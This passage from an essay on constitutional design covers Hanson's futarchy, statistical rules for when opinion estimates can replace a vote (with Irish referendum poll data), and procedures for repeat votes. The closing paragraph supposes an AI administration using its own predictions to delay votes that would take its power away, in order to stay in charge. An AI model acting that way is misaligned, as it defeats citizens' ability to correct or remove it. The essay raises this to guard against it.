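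The most serious objection is that no formula can contain everything people value. The town would have to decide how many minutes of drivers' time equal one disabled man's trip to hospital, and markets would sacrifice anything the formula left out. *Democracy on Mars 3* adds that people's moral and factual beliefs are persistently entangled. Hanson replies that representatives could improve the formula whenever they found a choice it got wrong. They could include rough measures, such as panels' ratings of a city's beauty, and courts could reject policies that violate basic rights. This reply is reasonable for harms that a later law can repair but weaker for permanent ones, because the veto market helps only if traders expect representatives to notice the flaw within a year.

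Market prices can also mislead when somebody else makes the decision. Suppose the town's score will be 70 in a boom and 50 in a slump, each equally likely, and the lane would lower it by 2 in either case. The council learns about the economy before the traders do, and builds the lane in 80 per cent of booms but only 20 per cent of slumps. The expected score is then 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64 if the council builds the lane, and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 if it doesn't. Accurate prices would therefore make the lane look 10 points better than no lane, even though it lowers the score.

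Hanson's main remedy is to let the market price determine the decision within a short, fixed period, so that the decision can't reflect information the traders lack. This is difficult for mixed constitutions, because a market that only advises a council leaves elected people responsible but gives less reliable advice. The council could let a lottery settle a small share of suitable decisions and cancel the bets on all the others. The bets that counted would then concern choices that didn't depend on the state of the economy.

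Futarchy also wouldn't give the shopkeeper an equal say over the bus lane, only a chance to bet on it. Hanson argues that rich traders lose money if they trade without good information, which limits their influence over prices, but this doesn't give everyone the same power. Futarchy may still be useful for narrow factual questions within a larger system, if the traders don't all rely on similar AI models.

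### When an estimate can stand

A mixed constitution could use estimates to settle clear questions and put doubtful ones to a vote. Suppose a tenants' group proposes that housing benefit pay unmarried couples as much as married ones. The estimating office puts support at 56 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a majority opposes the proposal depends on how many standard errors separate the estimate from 50 per cent.

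| Estimated support | Chance that the majority is the other way | The same chance if the office overstates support by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 62% | 0.1% | 4% |

A 4 per cent risk may sound small, but over 400 such decisions a year it would produce about 16 mistakes. One way to set a limit is to hold a vote whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the vote. If a vote costs £1 million and a mistake would do £50 million of harm, the limit is 2 per cent. In a normal distribution, that corresponds to 2.05 standard errors, so an estimate in favour of a change could stand only if

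estimated support − allowance for bias − 2.05 × standard error > 50

With a bias allowance of 5 points and a standard error of 4, support would have to exceed 63.2 per cent, so even the 62 per cent estimate would go to a vote. Interviewing 1,000 people would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 and the required support to 58.3 per cent. No number of interviews could bring it below 55 per cent, because interviewing more people would not reduce the bias allowance.

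The allowance should be based on the office's past errors in random audits, and 5 points may be too little. For Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers questioned 3,557 people as they left polling stations on the day of Ireland's 2024 referendums. In the survey, 41 per cent said they had voted for the family amendment, but 32 per cent of the votes counted were for it. For the care amendment, the figures were 32 and 26 per cent. The survey probably overstated support because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview.

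The office should also count undecided people against a change. RED C's *Referendums should pass, but could be closer than anticipated* reports that almost everyone still undecided before Ireland's 2015 marriage vote seems to have voted No. If the polling company had left them out, it would have predicted 80 per cent support. It counted them as No voters and predicted 69 per cent, much closer to the actual 62.

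Even these precautions would have failed on the care amendment, which voters rejected by almost three to one. A month before the vote, The Irish Times (2024) published a poll of 1,200 adults in which 59 per cent were in favour, 12 per cent against and 23 per cent undecided. Counting the undecided as opponents, 63 per cent of those who might vote were in favour. The rule would have required only 58 per cent for a sample of that size, so the estimate would have passed.

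In the same poll, 53 per cent of people said they knew "hardly anything at all" about the proposals. The constitution should therefore require a vote, after a period of public debate, whenever more than perhaps a third of people say this. It should also fix the limits in advance, so that the administration can't relax them to save a favourite project. Citizens should be able to demand a vote by petition, whatever the estimate.

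### When the parts disagree

At 56 per cent, the housing-benefit proposal has to go to a vote. Parliament publishes the text 16 weeks beforehand, and voters reject it by 54 per cent to 46. But the estimating office had registered a prediction that 60 per cent would favour equal payments after studying and discussing the question.

The prediction shouldn't override the vote. All six simulations of South Korea's nuclear-power deliberation ended with the wrong majority, and the apparent effect of knowledge on people's views can reverse quickly. In the Irish poll, better-informed people were more likely to oppose the amendments. In the exit survey a month later, 45 per cent of Yes voters on the family amendment rated their understanding at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 31 per cent of No voters. The two surveys asked about knowledge in different ways, but an office could have reached opposite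 conclusions about what informed voters wanted, depending on which survey it used.

The prediction could still be a reason to look at the question again. The old payments would continue while the state followed these steps:

1. Within three months, a citizens' assembly of 150 people studies the question. New organisers prepare the briefing, and nobody tells the members what the office predicted.
2. If 55 per cent of the members or fewer favour equal payments, the first vote stands and the office publishes its error.
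3. If more than 55 per cent do, the state sends their reasons to every voter, as Oregon does, and holds a second vote a year after the first.
4. The second result stands until after the next general election, whichever side wins.

A wrong prediction would then cost the state an assembly and perhaps a second vote, but it couldn't change the law by itself.

Governments could abuse second votes by asking again until they get the answer they want. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty in 2001, with 53.9 per cent against, and its Lisbon Treaty in 2008, with 53.4 per cent against. In both cases the government held another referendum 16 months later and won. Voters may have had good reasons to change their minds, but repeating a vote also makes a proposal more likely to pass by chance. If a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, depending on the events of the campaign,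 two attempts raise that to 51 per cent and three to 66. The constitution should therefore allow only one repeat. It should apply the same rule when voters approve something they are predicted to oppose on reflection. Otherwise, the administration could use second votes only against results it disliked.

When a dispute is about facts, the state should run a trial instead. If the assembly and the voters disagree because one believes equal payments would cost £50 million and the other £500 million, the state could introduce the payments in a few randomly chosen regions and measure the cost.

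In some cases the first vote should take effect at once. A CEV-like adviser couldn't delay a vote, because no assembly could test its long-range predictions. It could only publish its arguments, and citizens could then petition for another vote. Elections and votes to take a power away from the AI administration shouldn't wait for a second opinion either. Otherwise the administration could use a prediction from its own systems to stay in charge for another year.
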